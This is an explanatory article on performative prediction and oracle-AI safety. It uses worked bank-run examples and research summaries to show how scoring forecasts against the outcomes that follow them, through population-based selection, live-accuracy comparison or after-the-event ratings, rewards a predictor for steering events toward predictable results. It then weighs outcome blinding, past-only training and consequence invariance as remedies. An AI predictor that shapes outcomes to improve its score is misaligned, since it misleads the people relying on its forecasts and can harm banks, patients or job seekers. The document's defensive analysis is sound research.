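# Keeping outcomes from shaping a predictor's incentives: outcome blinding, past-only training data and consequence invariance

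## How a prediction can change its own outcome, and when training rewards that

A predictor is a model that answers a question with a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay by LawZero, a research group that designs such models, gives the example of asking whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The predictor returns a number such as 0.05. Banks use predictors to judge whether a borrower will default, hospitals use them to identify patients who are likely to die, and employment offices use them to judge who will stay out of work. Developers train these models on questions whose answers are already known, adjusting the model until its probabilities fit those answers.

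A prediction can change the chance of some events, such as a loan default but not rain in Montreal, because somebody reads the prediction and acts on it. The outcome then partly reflects the predictor's own effect, so a developer who uses outcomes to train a predictor or to choose between models may reward a predictor for having changed the event. Researchers have proposed several rules to prevent this, which differ in what they let into training. Comparing them requires knowing where the reward comes from, which takes a little algebra.

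### Why squared error rewards honesty

Each training question comes with a label y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of an answer q is the squared gap between the two, (q − y)², and lower is better. Suppose the event has a fixed chance p. With probability p it happens and the answer costs (1 − q)²; otherwise the answer costs q². The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

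Only the first piece depends on the answer, and it is smallest when q = p. The second piece comes from chance itself, so even a perfectly informed forecaster incurs it. For an event with a 30% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for the honest answer of 0.3, 0.25 for hedging at 0.5, and 0.30 for answering 0.

Statisticians call a score proper if nobody can expect to do better than by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. But the argument for honesty assumes that the chance of the event, p, stays fixed as the report, q, varies, so it doesn't apply when the report changes that chance.

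### When the answer moves the event

In machine learning, a prediction is usually called performative if releasing it changes the chance of the event it is about. The term comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's first example, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its event less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which can prompt public-health measures that stop the spread and make the forecast look wrong afterwards.

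Self-fulfilling errors are harder to catch than self-defeating ones. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) compares two cases. In the first, a model learns that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern is real, but it exists because hospitals used to send asthmatics straight to intensive care. If doctors admitted only patients with a high predicted risk, asthmatics would go home and do worse, and someone would probably notice that the predictions had failed. In the second, an employment office withholds its better training courses from people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They stay unemployed, so the predictions look highly accurate.

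A prediction can change its own outcome only if it is released, meaning that someone outside the training process can read it and act on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, says that this effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people. That claim is too strong, because a forecast about a person changes nothing if no one reads it.

To put the influence into the algebra, let f(q) be the chance of the event once the answer q is out. Take a newspaper that publishes a model's probability that depositors will rush to empty a certain bank. (The setting comes from Oesterheld and colleagues; the numbers here are simpler than theirs.) Suppose that

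f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q.

The chance of a run is 20% if the paper prints 0 and 70% if it prints 1. Most answers are wrong once printed. For example, if the paper prints 0.2, the chance becomes 0.3. Only q = 0.4 is correct once printed, because the chance is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Such an answer is called a self-consistent prediction, or a fixed point of f.

Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can remain correct after people have reacted to it. If f has no jumps, at least one self-consistent answer always exists, and if people respond less than one for one, there is exactly one. With a jump, there may be none. For example, if regulators rescue the bank when the forecast passes 50% but not otherwise, any forecast above 50% may be too high and any below it too low. There can also be several self-consistent answers. The curve in the original bank-run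 example has them at 10%, 60% and 90%, which are equally honest forecasts but imply very different prospects for the bank.

Readers don't always want self-consistency, either. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask a system to identify future risks would like its warnings to be self-defeating. Self-consistency is still a reasonable standard of honesty, because a reader can conclude nothing from an answer that may differ from f(q) by any amount.

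### The accuracy term and the steering term

Put f(q) where the fixed chance p used to stand. The expected Brier loss of releasing q becomes

L(q) = f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = q² − 2q·f(q) + f(q).

Its slope, the quantity that determines which way an optimiser moves the answer, is

L′(q) = 2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q),

where f′(q) measures how strongly the chance of the event responds to a small change in the answer. The first term rewards accuracy. It pulls the answer towards f(q) and vanishes when the two agree. The second term rewards steering, which means choosing an answer for its effect on the outcome instead of for its accuracy. It vanishes if the answer has no influence, or if the answer happens to be exactly one half.

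The reason for the second term is easier to see when the same loss is written as (q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)). The right-hand part is again the loss due to chance, which is highest when the event is a coin toss and zero when it is certain. A weather forecaster can't reduce this part, but a predictor with influence can, by pushing the event's probability towards 0 or 1. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, draw the same distinction for a system that recommends news. Its accuracy improves if it gets better at predicting clicks, but also if it changes who its users are so that their clicks are easier to predict.

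For the bank the figures come out as follows.

| Released answer q | Chance of a run f(q) | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The self-consistent forecast, 0.4, has a loss of 0.24. The total loss is 0.2 + 0.1q, so it falls as the forecast q falls, and a predictor rewarded for its influence ends up forecasting 0, with a loss of 0.20. A run then happens 20% of the time, after a forecast that it would never happen. Moving the forecast from 0.4 to 0 adds 0.04 to the loss because the forecast is less accurate, but removes 0.08 because the outcome is more predictable.

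The false reassurance halves the risk of a run only by luck. If the depositors are slightly more nervous, with f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, the self-consistent answer is 0.6, again with an expected loss of 0.24. The lowest loss is again 0.20, but the predictor now reaches it by answering 1, and a run follows 80% of the time. The Brier score favours weeks that are easy to predict, whether or not a run happens. On the original bank-run curve, none of the three self-consistent answers minimises the expected loss. The best-scoring answer is 100%, after which a run happens in 94.6% of cases.

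### How large the distortion gets

Setting the slope to zero gives q − f(q) = f′(q)(q − ½), so the error in the best-scoring answer grows with the strength of the influence and with the answer's distance from one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general bound on this error. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, the bound is half the maximum steepness of f. In the bank example the bound is 25 percentage points, and the answer of 0 is off by 20.

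Most cases are less extreme than an answer of 0 or 1. Perdomo and colleagues work through the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on a feature of the coin, with strength μ, and partly on the score the model assigns, with strength ε. If scores had no influence, the model's answer would differ from 50% by μ. When they do, a self-consistent answer, which matches the resulting chance of heads, differs by μ/(1 − ε), and the answer that minimises the loss the model actually incurs differs by μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, for a coin whose feature favours heads, the three answers are 60%, about 64% and 75%. The 75% answer scores best, even though heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time.

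Self-defeating influence does much less damage under this score. If f(q) = 0.6 − 0.5q, the self-consistent answer is again 0.4, while the best-scoring answer is 0.425 and lowers the loss by about 0.001. Exaggerating a risk in order to reduce it also makes the prediction less accurate, so the changes in the two terms partly offset each other.

Strong self-fulfilling influence is the troubling case because it makes good accuracy after release poor evidence that a predictor is not steering. Let f(q) = 0.08 + 0.8q, with the self-consistent answer still at 0.4. The best-scoring answer is 0, and the event then happens 8% of the time. An auditor comparing forecasts with results would find an error of only 8 points, smaller than in the weaker example, even though the predictor has pushed the event's probability much further from the 40% that would have followed an honest forecast.

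For yes-or-no questions, a better choice of score can in principle remove the problem. Given a limit on how steep f can be, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scores that bring the best-scoring answer as close as one likes to the chance that follows it. Such scores are hard to train with, because the penalty for a given mistake is exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. If several self-consistent answers exist, the score also still rewards one of them more than the rest. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear influence, the best-scoring report under the Brier score was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported and the actual distribution. The remedy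 therefore has to come mostly from how developers train predictors, and only a little from the choice of score.

### Why fixed labels leave the steering term out

A predictor trained with a Brier score does not always learn to steer. In ordinary training, the optimiser works through a file of questions and labels. For each question, it treats the label y as a constant and computes the slope of (q − y)², which is 2(q − y). If the labels come from weeks in which the newspaper had printed some answer q₀, the average slope over those weeks is 2(q − f(q₀)). This is only the accuracy term, with no f′, because changing q on the training computer does not change what depositors did in those weeks.

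The steering term requires comparing what followed the answer given with what would have followed a different one, and the file does not contain that comparison. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), a paper on prediction in social networks, distinguishes a stable predictor, which does well in hindsight on the data it brought about, from an optimal one, which has to do well against the data that other predictors would have brought about. Oesterheld and colleagues accordingly recommend procedures that hold f(q) fixed while choosing q, such as repeated retraining on fresh labels. Under suitable conditions these procedures settle on self-consistent answers, and which one they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on which is easiest to predict.

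However, the steering term comes back if a developer chooses between predictors by what happened after their own answers were released. Suppose a developer releases two predictors to two similar sets of banks, one answering 0.4 and the other 0, and keeps whichever has the lower Brier loss at the end of the year. The developer keeps the second, which has a loss of 0.20 against 0.24 for the first. This happens even if nobody computes f′ or knows that depositors read the paper.

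"Incentive" is the usual word for this, but it is easily misread. Krueger and colleagues define it without reference to motives. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve measured performance. It is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the newspaper example, answering 0 scores better, so the incentive to answer 0 is present under any training method. Training on fixed labels hides it, and selection on live results reveals it. They add that hiding an incentive doesn't rule out the behaviour, which may still appear by accident.

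LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. The footballer does this on purpose, but a predictor can produce the same pattern without any plan if its training process keeps the versions whose forecasts came true.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* introduces the term "consequence-blind" for a predictor that ignores the effect of its own answer when choosing it. The term describes the trained model rather than what training rewards. Removing a reward for steering outcomes makes a consequence-blind model more likely, but does not by itself show that training has produced one.

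### Three rules, and two things a rule can restrict

Outcome feedback is any route by which events after a prediction's release affect which predictor training produces. The rules below all aim to cut off this feedback, or at least the harmful part of it.

Outcome blinding keeps the outcomes of released predictions out of training. The literature has no settled term for this, so the name here is descriptive. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposed a version in which a system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores only the hidden answers, whose content cannot have influenced what happened.

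Past-only training uses only records from before a fixed cutoff. The predictor had given no answers by then, so the records contain no reactions to its answers for it to learn from. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers the rule for a related purpose, to make a model less likely to predict text as though a hostile superintelligent AI had written it.

Consequence invariance requires that training never favour a predictor because of the effects that releasing its answers would have. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, apply this requirement to the training objective, the updates and the choice among saved versions of the model. But they allow future datasets to include later events as ordinary observations, including the effects of earlier releases.

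Outcome blinding and past-only training restrict which data may be used, while consequence invariance restricts what training may reward. Suppose a record shows that the newspaper printed 0.7 on Monday and depositors emptied the bank on Wednesday. Outcome blinding excludes this record. Past-only training admits it if both days fall before the cutoff, which can happen when the forecast came from an older model. Consequence invariance also admits it, and a later predictor may learn from it that a printed 0.7 frightens depositors. That predictor may learn the whole curve f, including how steep it is. But the developer may not let f′ into the slope that shapes the predictor's answers, or prefer one version of the model over another because calmer weeks followed its forecasts.

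An inspector can check a data rule against a list of records and their dates, but outcomes can still shape a predictor whose training data passes. A team could remove every later outcome from its dataset, then release whichever of five saved versions had the best live Brier score. For outcome blinding to work, "training" has to include that final choice. A reward rule already covers the choice, but it is harder to check because the inspector has to find every point at which a person or program compares predictors and determine what the comparison depends on.

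## Finding where outcomes enter training

Whichever rule a developer adopts, the first step is to audit the routes by which outcomes can feed back into training. Many of these routes don't look like training. For example, outcomes may enter through a dashboard that ranks this month's models by accuracy, or through a survey of how useful readers found last month's forecasts.

Each route rewards steering if the developer compares what happened after one answer with what happened after another. Scoring every candidate answer against the same recorded outcome doesn't reward steering, although an earlier answer may have helped cause that outcome, and the new model learns from it.

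| Route | What the developer compares | Does it reward steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on released answers | Outcomes that followed different answers | Yes |
| Periodic retraining on new records | Different answers, scored on the same outcomes | No, but the outcomes include effects of earlier answers |
| Choosing among released models by live accuracy | Outcomes that followed different models' answers | Yes |
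| Human ratings given after the event | Usually, ratings of different answers to different events | Usually; not if raters compare answers to the same event |

### Reinforcement learning on released answers

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it tries and becomes more likely to give the answers that were rewarded more. Suppose a model makes the newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, with f(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q. It answers 0 in some weeks and 0.4 in others, and the developer computes the reward from what depositors did next. The average Brier loss is 0.20 after a 0 and 0.24 after a 0.4, so training makes the model more likely to answer 0.

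Krueger and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally encourages a system to change its surroundings when this raises performance. People want this from a system that steers a car, but not from one that forecasts traffic.

Reinforcement learning on old questions doesn't reward steering, because the model's answers can't change outcomes that are already on record. Updating the model every night on the day's results doesn't reward steering either, if the developer treats each result as a fixed label. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated gradient descent. So an auditor who knows only that "the model trains on live outcomes" can't tell whether training rewards steering without seeing how the outcome enters the calculation.

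Making the reward short-sighted, so that each answer is rewarded only for the event it was about, leaves the main incentive in place, because that is the event the answer is most likely to influence. Short-sighted rewards are meant to remove a different incentive, which is to give answers that make later questions easier, and they can fail even at that. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that maximizes only the present reward should always defect, although it would earn more by always cooperating.

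One experiment used Q-learning, a standard method, with future rewards given zero weight. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still ended up cooperating most of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves and came with good rewards. This made cooperation look better than it was. The result depended on a special starting state and one artificial memory, without which the agent always learned to defect. It is therefore evidence that the leak is possible, but little evidence of how common it is.

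### Retraining on new records

Companies often retrain a predictor when its accuracy drops. They collect the outcomes that followed the current model's answers, find the model that would have scored best on them, release that model, and repeat the process. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization.

To see what it does, separate the answer that depositors read, r, from the answer the developer is now scoring, q. The expected Brier loss is

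L(q | r) = f(r)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(r))q².

With r fixed, the best choice is q = f(r), so each round of retraining replaces the old answer with the chance of a run that the old answer produced. If the newspaper starts by printing 0.8, a run follows 60% of the time, so the next model answers 0.6. The chance of a run then falls to 50%, so the model after that answers 0.5, and the next two answer 0.45 and 0.425. Each round halves the gap to the self-consistent answer of 0.4, and after six rounds the gap is below one percentage point.

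In this notation, an answer q is stable by Perdomo and colleagues' definitions if L(q | q) is at most L(q′ | q) for every q′, and optimal if L(q | q) is at most L(q′ | q′) for every q′. For this bank, the stable answer is 0.4 and the optimal answer is 0. Retraining stops at 0.4 because no round compares a world in which the newspaper printed 0.4 with one in which it printed 0. Retraining even undoes steering that has some other cause. If the newspaper starts by printing 0, later models answer 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35.

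Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how strongly outcomes respond to the model. The outcome distributions that two models bring about differ by at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The minimum curvature of the loss is γ, which is larger when the data determine the best model more precisely, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, and ε is the steepness of f. The condition is then that f has a steepness below 1, so people's response must change by less than the prediction does. The newspaper's readers meet this condition, with a steepness of 0.5.

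This condition is hard for larger models to meet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if outcomes respond too strongly. A neural network's loss generally lacks that curvature in the network's parameters, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence for a language model. In a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The best-scoring forecast is exactly one half, which makes the event impossible.

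Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. For example, suppose drivers avoid a road when they read that it will be jammed, with f(q) = 1 − q. Starting from 0.8, retraining on only the latest round alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. If the developer instead gives the last two rounds equal weight, the forecasts are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.65, 0.43 and 0.46, and the swings around 0.5 die out.

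*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that most earlier guarantees of this kind assume that small changes in predictions produce only small changes in outcomes.

Retraining may converge to a model that scores badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst-scoring one. This happens for a bank with f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The steepness is below 1, so retraining converges to an answer of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25. Every other answer has a lower loss, down to 0.10 for answers of 0 and 1. A developer who compares the retrained model's live accuracy with that of any other released model will therefore tend to discard the retrained model, even though it is the honest one.

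When the predictor is a language model, its own text can also become training data. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that repeated training on generated text could increase, reduce or reverse political bias, depending on the political lean of the initial human-written data. This route also lets past answers shape the model without rewarding any answer for its consequences.

Past influence can still do great harm. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast of failure is below 0.3, and a 98% chance otherwise, because depositors panic at 0.3. Retraining from a forecast of 0.25 gives a model that correctly answers 0.10, while retraining from 0.35 gives one that correctly answers 0.98. A starting difference of ten percentage points, perhaps from a random feature of the first dataset, therefore raises the bank's chance of failing from 10% to 98%. Both models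 are stable, and retraining doesn't favour either one.

### Choosing between models by live accuracy

Suppose the developer now compares the two models by releasing them to separate groups of similar banks. The calm model has an expected Brier loss of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the alarming model has one of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. The alarming model scores better, with less than a quarter of the calm model's loss, even though nearly all the banks that relied on it fail.

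This doesn't take much data. With ten banks in each group, failing independently of one another, the alarming model has the lower average loss about 86% of the time. Checking whether the forecasts match the results won't expose the problem either, because both models are perfectly calibrated. The alarming forecasts stay accurate after release, but for what Zezulka and Genin call the wrong reason.

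Comparisons between models depend heavily on which answers the public saw. Suppose the developer releases only one model and scores the others in private on the same outcomes. If the newspaper prints 0.8 for the ordinary bank-run example, a run follows 60% of the time. The published answer then has an expected loss of 0.28, an unpublished 0.6 has 0.24, and an unpublished 0.4 has 0.28. The developer picks 0.6, as in a round of retraining. This comparison doesn't reward steering, but it can protect a self-fulfilling model from replacement. If readers of the other bank's forecast have seen 0.98, an unpublished answer of 0.10 has an expected loss of about 0.79, even though it would have been correct if the newspaper had printed it.

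Krueger and colleagues tested what happens when developers add this kind of selection to ordinary training. In their simplest experiment, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is always zero. But whenever the prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number isn't random in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round but makes the other number easier to predict in the next.

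Under ordinary gradient descent, learners almost never learned to exaggerate. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often learned to exaggerate, even though the loss function stayed the same.

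The game against one's own previous move gave a similar result. Learners trained by ordinary short-sighted reinforcement learning defected, as intended, but adding population-based training led many of them to cooperate. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent selection. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that happens to behave profitably, and frequent copying spreads that behavior.

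Population-based training produced some cooperation even when it selected after every round, so its effect does not come only from judging learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. The researchers also tried an outer loop that used reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over each interval. With that loop, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. The researchers suggest that population-based training also picks up the correlation between a learner's present habits and the situation those habits have already created. Developers therefore cannot assume that frequent, short evaluations are safe.

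Their largest experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article made readers more interested in its subject, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict which article a reader would click. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection, using the same random seeds. Selection consisted only of replacing the less accurate learners with copies of the more accurate ones every ten steps.

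With selection, accuracy rose faster. Readers' interests also changed faster and moved further from where they started, and the mix of readers shifted sooner, typically until only one type was left. At the same accuracy, learners under selection had changed their audience more than ordinary learners had if accuracy was above 60%, and less if it was below. The researchers took this to suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, a selection process that looks harmless with a weak model may become harmful as the model improves.

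These results all come from small simulations whose designers had built in an opportunity for influence. In the simulated news service, readers changed even without selection, and the pattern held only when the starting audience was evenly mixed and the audience changed faster than individual tastes. The experiments are good evidence that selection can reward influence that ordinary training doesn't reward, but they don't establish how large the effect would be for a commercial forecasting model.

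Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of its environment after every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, a competitor then gets the benefit. Swapping brought the undesirable behaviour close to its ordinary level in the two simple tests, although up to 20% of moves in the game were still cooperative when ten learners faced selection after every round. It didn't help in the news service, where the environments became so different that a good recommender for one was a poor recommender for another. Swapping can also only redirect benefits that arrive after the learner moves. If an answer influences the event on which the developer scores it, the learner gets the benefit before it moves.

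A better approach is to compare predictors on events they have jointly influenced. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) studies predictors that compete for accuracy in a zero-sum contest, where one gains only what the others lose. The predictors forecast the results of several possible actions, and a decision maker reads the forecasts and picks an action. Hudson proves that under suitable decision rules, no predictor gains from pushing the decision maker towards an action with a predictable result.

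The same idea works for the newspaper. Suppose that it prints the average, m, of two models' answers, q₁ and q₂, and that the developer subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. The loss due to chance is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

2(q₁ − q₂)(m − f(m)).

If the second model answers 0.4, this comes to ½(q₁ − 0.4)², which is never below zero and reaches zero only if the first model also answers 0.4. An answer of 0 won by 0.04 when the two models served separate banks, but here it loses by 0.08. In Hudson's toy-environment experiments, training on a zero-sum objective also removed steering that models had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than just removing the incentive.

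Competition between companies seldom works like this. Hudson lists it, alongside population-based training, among the ways steering could arise even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its answers. Each vendor's forecasts influence the affairs of different customers, who may then leave a vendor whose forecasts scored poorly for one whose forecasts came true. An audit that covers only the developer's computers will miss this selection, especially if the developer copies whatever the successful vendor does.

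### Ratings given after the event

Developers of language models often ask people to rate answers and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The main model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters know how a predicted event turned out, their ratings carry the outcome into training even though no outcome appears in the dataset.

Suppose raters see released forecasts for the banks that fail when depositors panic, and mark each forecast by subtracting its Brier loss from 1 and multiplying by 100. Forecasts of 0.98 average 98 marks, and forecasts of 0.10 average 91. A reward model fitted to these marks will score the alarming forecast higher, just as selection by live accuracy did.

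The result is different if raters compare two answers about the same event. After a bank has failed, a rater shown 0.98 and 0.10 will choose 0.98, whichever one the newspaper printed. The failure then works like an ordinary label. The published answer may have influenced it, but the rating doesn't reward either answer for having caused it.

Real raters are unlikely to apply the Brier score. They may reward a forecast because they liked what followed, and training then favours answers that bring about popular outcomes instead of predictable ones. Answers can also change the raters. Krueger and colleagues argue that any system trained on human feedback might do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy, though they did not test this in their experiments.

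Collecting ratings before the event prevents a published forecast from influencing its rating by changing the event, but the forecast can still influence the rating by changing the rater's opinions. An auditor therefore needs to know when each rater gave their rating, whether they knew the outcome, and whether they had read the published forecast.

### How far the best-scoring answer can lie from an honest one

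Once a route rewards steering, the damage depends on how strongly people respond and on how the developer scores the answers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score fully avoids the problem. For any such score and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, people can respond in a way that makes this probability the only self-consistent answer but gives some other answer a better score. This can happen even when the outcome's probability always shifts by less than the forecast does. The proof uses people who believe almost anything they read, so that an extreme forecast nearly fulfils itself and loses little accuracy.

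If someone draws the response curve at random from a broad family of smooth curves, a best-scoring answer strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of also being self-consistent.

Under the Brier score, the error of the best-scoring answer (its gap from the resulting chance of the event) is at most L/2, or half the maximum steepness. Oesterheld and colleagues also bound the distance between the best-scoring answer and the self-consistent one. This distance includes how far the steering has moved the event's chance, and for yes-or-no questions under the Brier score it is at most L/(2(1 − L)). For the logarithmic score, the factor of one half drops to about 0.22 in both bounds.

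| Steepness of f | Largest error, Brier | Largest distance, Brier | Largest error, logarithmic | Largest distance, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | No useful limit | 0.18 | 0.89 |

For the newspaper's bank, with a steepness of 0.5, the best-scoring answer under the logarithmic score is about 17.6%, and a run then happens 28.8% of the time. This error of 11 points is the largest the bound allows, but still smaller than the 20 points under the Brier score. The logarithmic score does better here because it so heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong.

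Perdomo and colleagues give a more general bound that covers models with many parameters. It limits the distance between a stable and an optimal model to 2εK/γ, where K is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the newspaper's bank the limit is 1, the whole range of possible answers, so the bound is informative only when influence is weak.

The two measures can also differ in practice. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations with five outcomes, the best-scoring report was on average 0.15 away from the self-consistent one, which is 1.5 times its average error. The distance exceeded 0.21 in a quarter of the simulated cases. A developer who measures only the error of released forecasts will therefore tend to underestimate how far those forecasts have moved events.

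If people respond more strongly than one for one, there is no useful limit on the distance, and there may be several self-consistent answers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, among those answers, every strictly proper score is best at either the highest or the lowest. For the bank-run curve with self-consistent answers at 10%, 60% and 90%, the Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally, and both better than 60%. The bank that fails at the panic threshold has self-consistent answers at 10% and 98%, and 98% gets the better expected Brier score because the outcome is more certain there.

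Researchers have looked for scores without this flaw. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in one model of yes-or-no forecasting with audits. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers forecasts that give the chance of an event under each possible reaction to the forecast. If the forecast affects the event only through that reaction, a correct forecast always exists, because the chance of the event given the reaction doesn't depend on the forecast.

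The forecaster can still gain by misreporting. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a manager chooses whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. With honest forecasts, the manager picks the first project and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first project, the manager picks the second and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. Nobody learns that the first forecast was wrong, because the first project is never carried out. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further limits on how people react to forecasts, no ordinary score that is useful in practice makes honest reporting the best policy in every case.

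Their remedy is to estimate the loss due to chance and take it out of the score. Suppose that n similar banks receive the same forecast q, and a fraction p̂ of them fail. The developer scores the forecast by

(p̂ − q)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for the luck of seeing only n banks. On average the result is exactly (f(q) − q)², the part of the loss that comes from inaccuracy. In the bank-run example, the answer of 0 now has an expected loss of 0.04 and the honest answer of 0.4 has none, so selecting on this score no longer rewards the false reassurance. The developer needs at least two comparable events for every forecast, so the method can't be used for one-off questions such as who wins an election.

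The corrected score also doesn't distinguish between honest answers. The forecasts of 0.10 and 0.98 both have an expected loss of zero, so a developer who selects by this score is as likely to keep the one that ruins the bank as the one that doesn't. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper produced with the help of an AI assistant, proposes that a predictor should report a set of probabilities instead of one. The paper defines the set so that it stays correct after people have read it, and the set shrinks to a single number when the answer has no influence. If the set for this bank contained both 0.10 and 0.98, depositors could at least see how much depended on their own reaction.

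## Training only on data from before a cutoff date

Training only on data from before a cutoff date excludes every record made after it, so the developer doesn't need to work out which outcomes the predictor influenced. It is hard to choose a date that excludes the influence the developer is worried about, and to keep later information out of the training data.

### Which date to choose

The latest cutoff that excludes reactions to the predictor itself is the day before its release. This keeps the most data, but also reactions to every earlier forecaster, including previous versions of the same predictor. A developer who replaces the model every year and moves the cutoff to each new release date is therefore just retraining periodically. To do more than that, the developer has to keep the same cutoff when replacing the model. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, fix the dataset only during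 one training run.

A cutoff before similar forecasters came into use removes their influence too. In the bank-run example, if runs happened in 25% of weeks before any newspaper printed forecasts, a model trained on those weeks predicts a run with probability 0.25. No published forecast affected that figure, but it is the rate when no forecasts are published, so it may be wrong once the newspaper prints it.

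Finding this date takes some knowledge of the field. Banks were scoring loan applicants with statistical models long before anyone used a language model, so lending records unaffected by such scores are decades old. If the employment office that assigns places on its better courses by predicted risk has used a score since 2015, the cutoff has to fall before then, because a new predictor trained on later records would learn the old score's self-fulfilling errors.

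Text written before the cutoff can also contain earlier forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that people bet on questions, and explain their bets in public, long before the answer is known. For example, a market on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 had been running since May 2023. A model trained on such pages may repeat the crowd's probability instead of forming its own, and the forecast it repeats may be one that influenced the event.

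The third option is a cutoff before AI-written text became common, which means before about the end of 2022. This is meant to keep a model from learning to write like AI systems. It does little to remove the effects of older statistical scores, which had already influenced records for decades.

| Cutoff | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Before this predictor's release | Reactions to its own answers | Reactions to earlier versions and to other forecasters |
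| Before similar forecasters came into use | Reactions to those forecasters as well | Reactions to human forecasts, such as polls |
| Before AI-written text was common | Most text by AI systems | Outcomes that older statistical scores influenced |

### Old outcomes are still usable as labels

A model trained with a cutoff can still learn from outcomes before that date. If the cutoff is the end of 2019, a developer may take a question asked in March 2018, score the model's answer against what happened in December 2018, and adjust the model accordingly. The developer may even use reinforcement learning on such questions.

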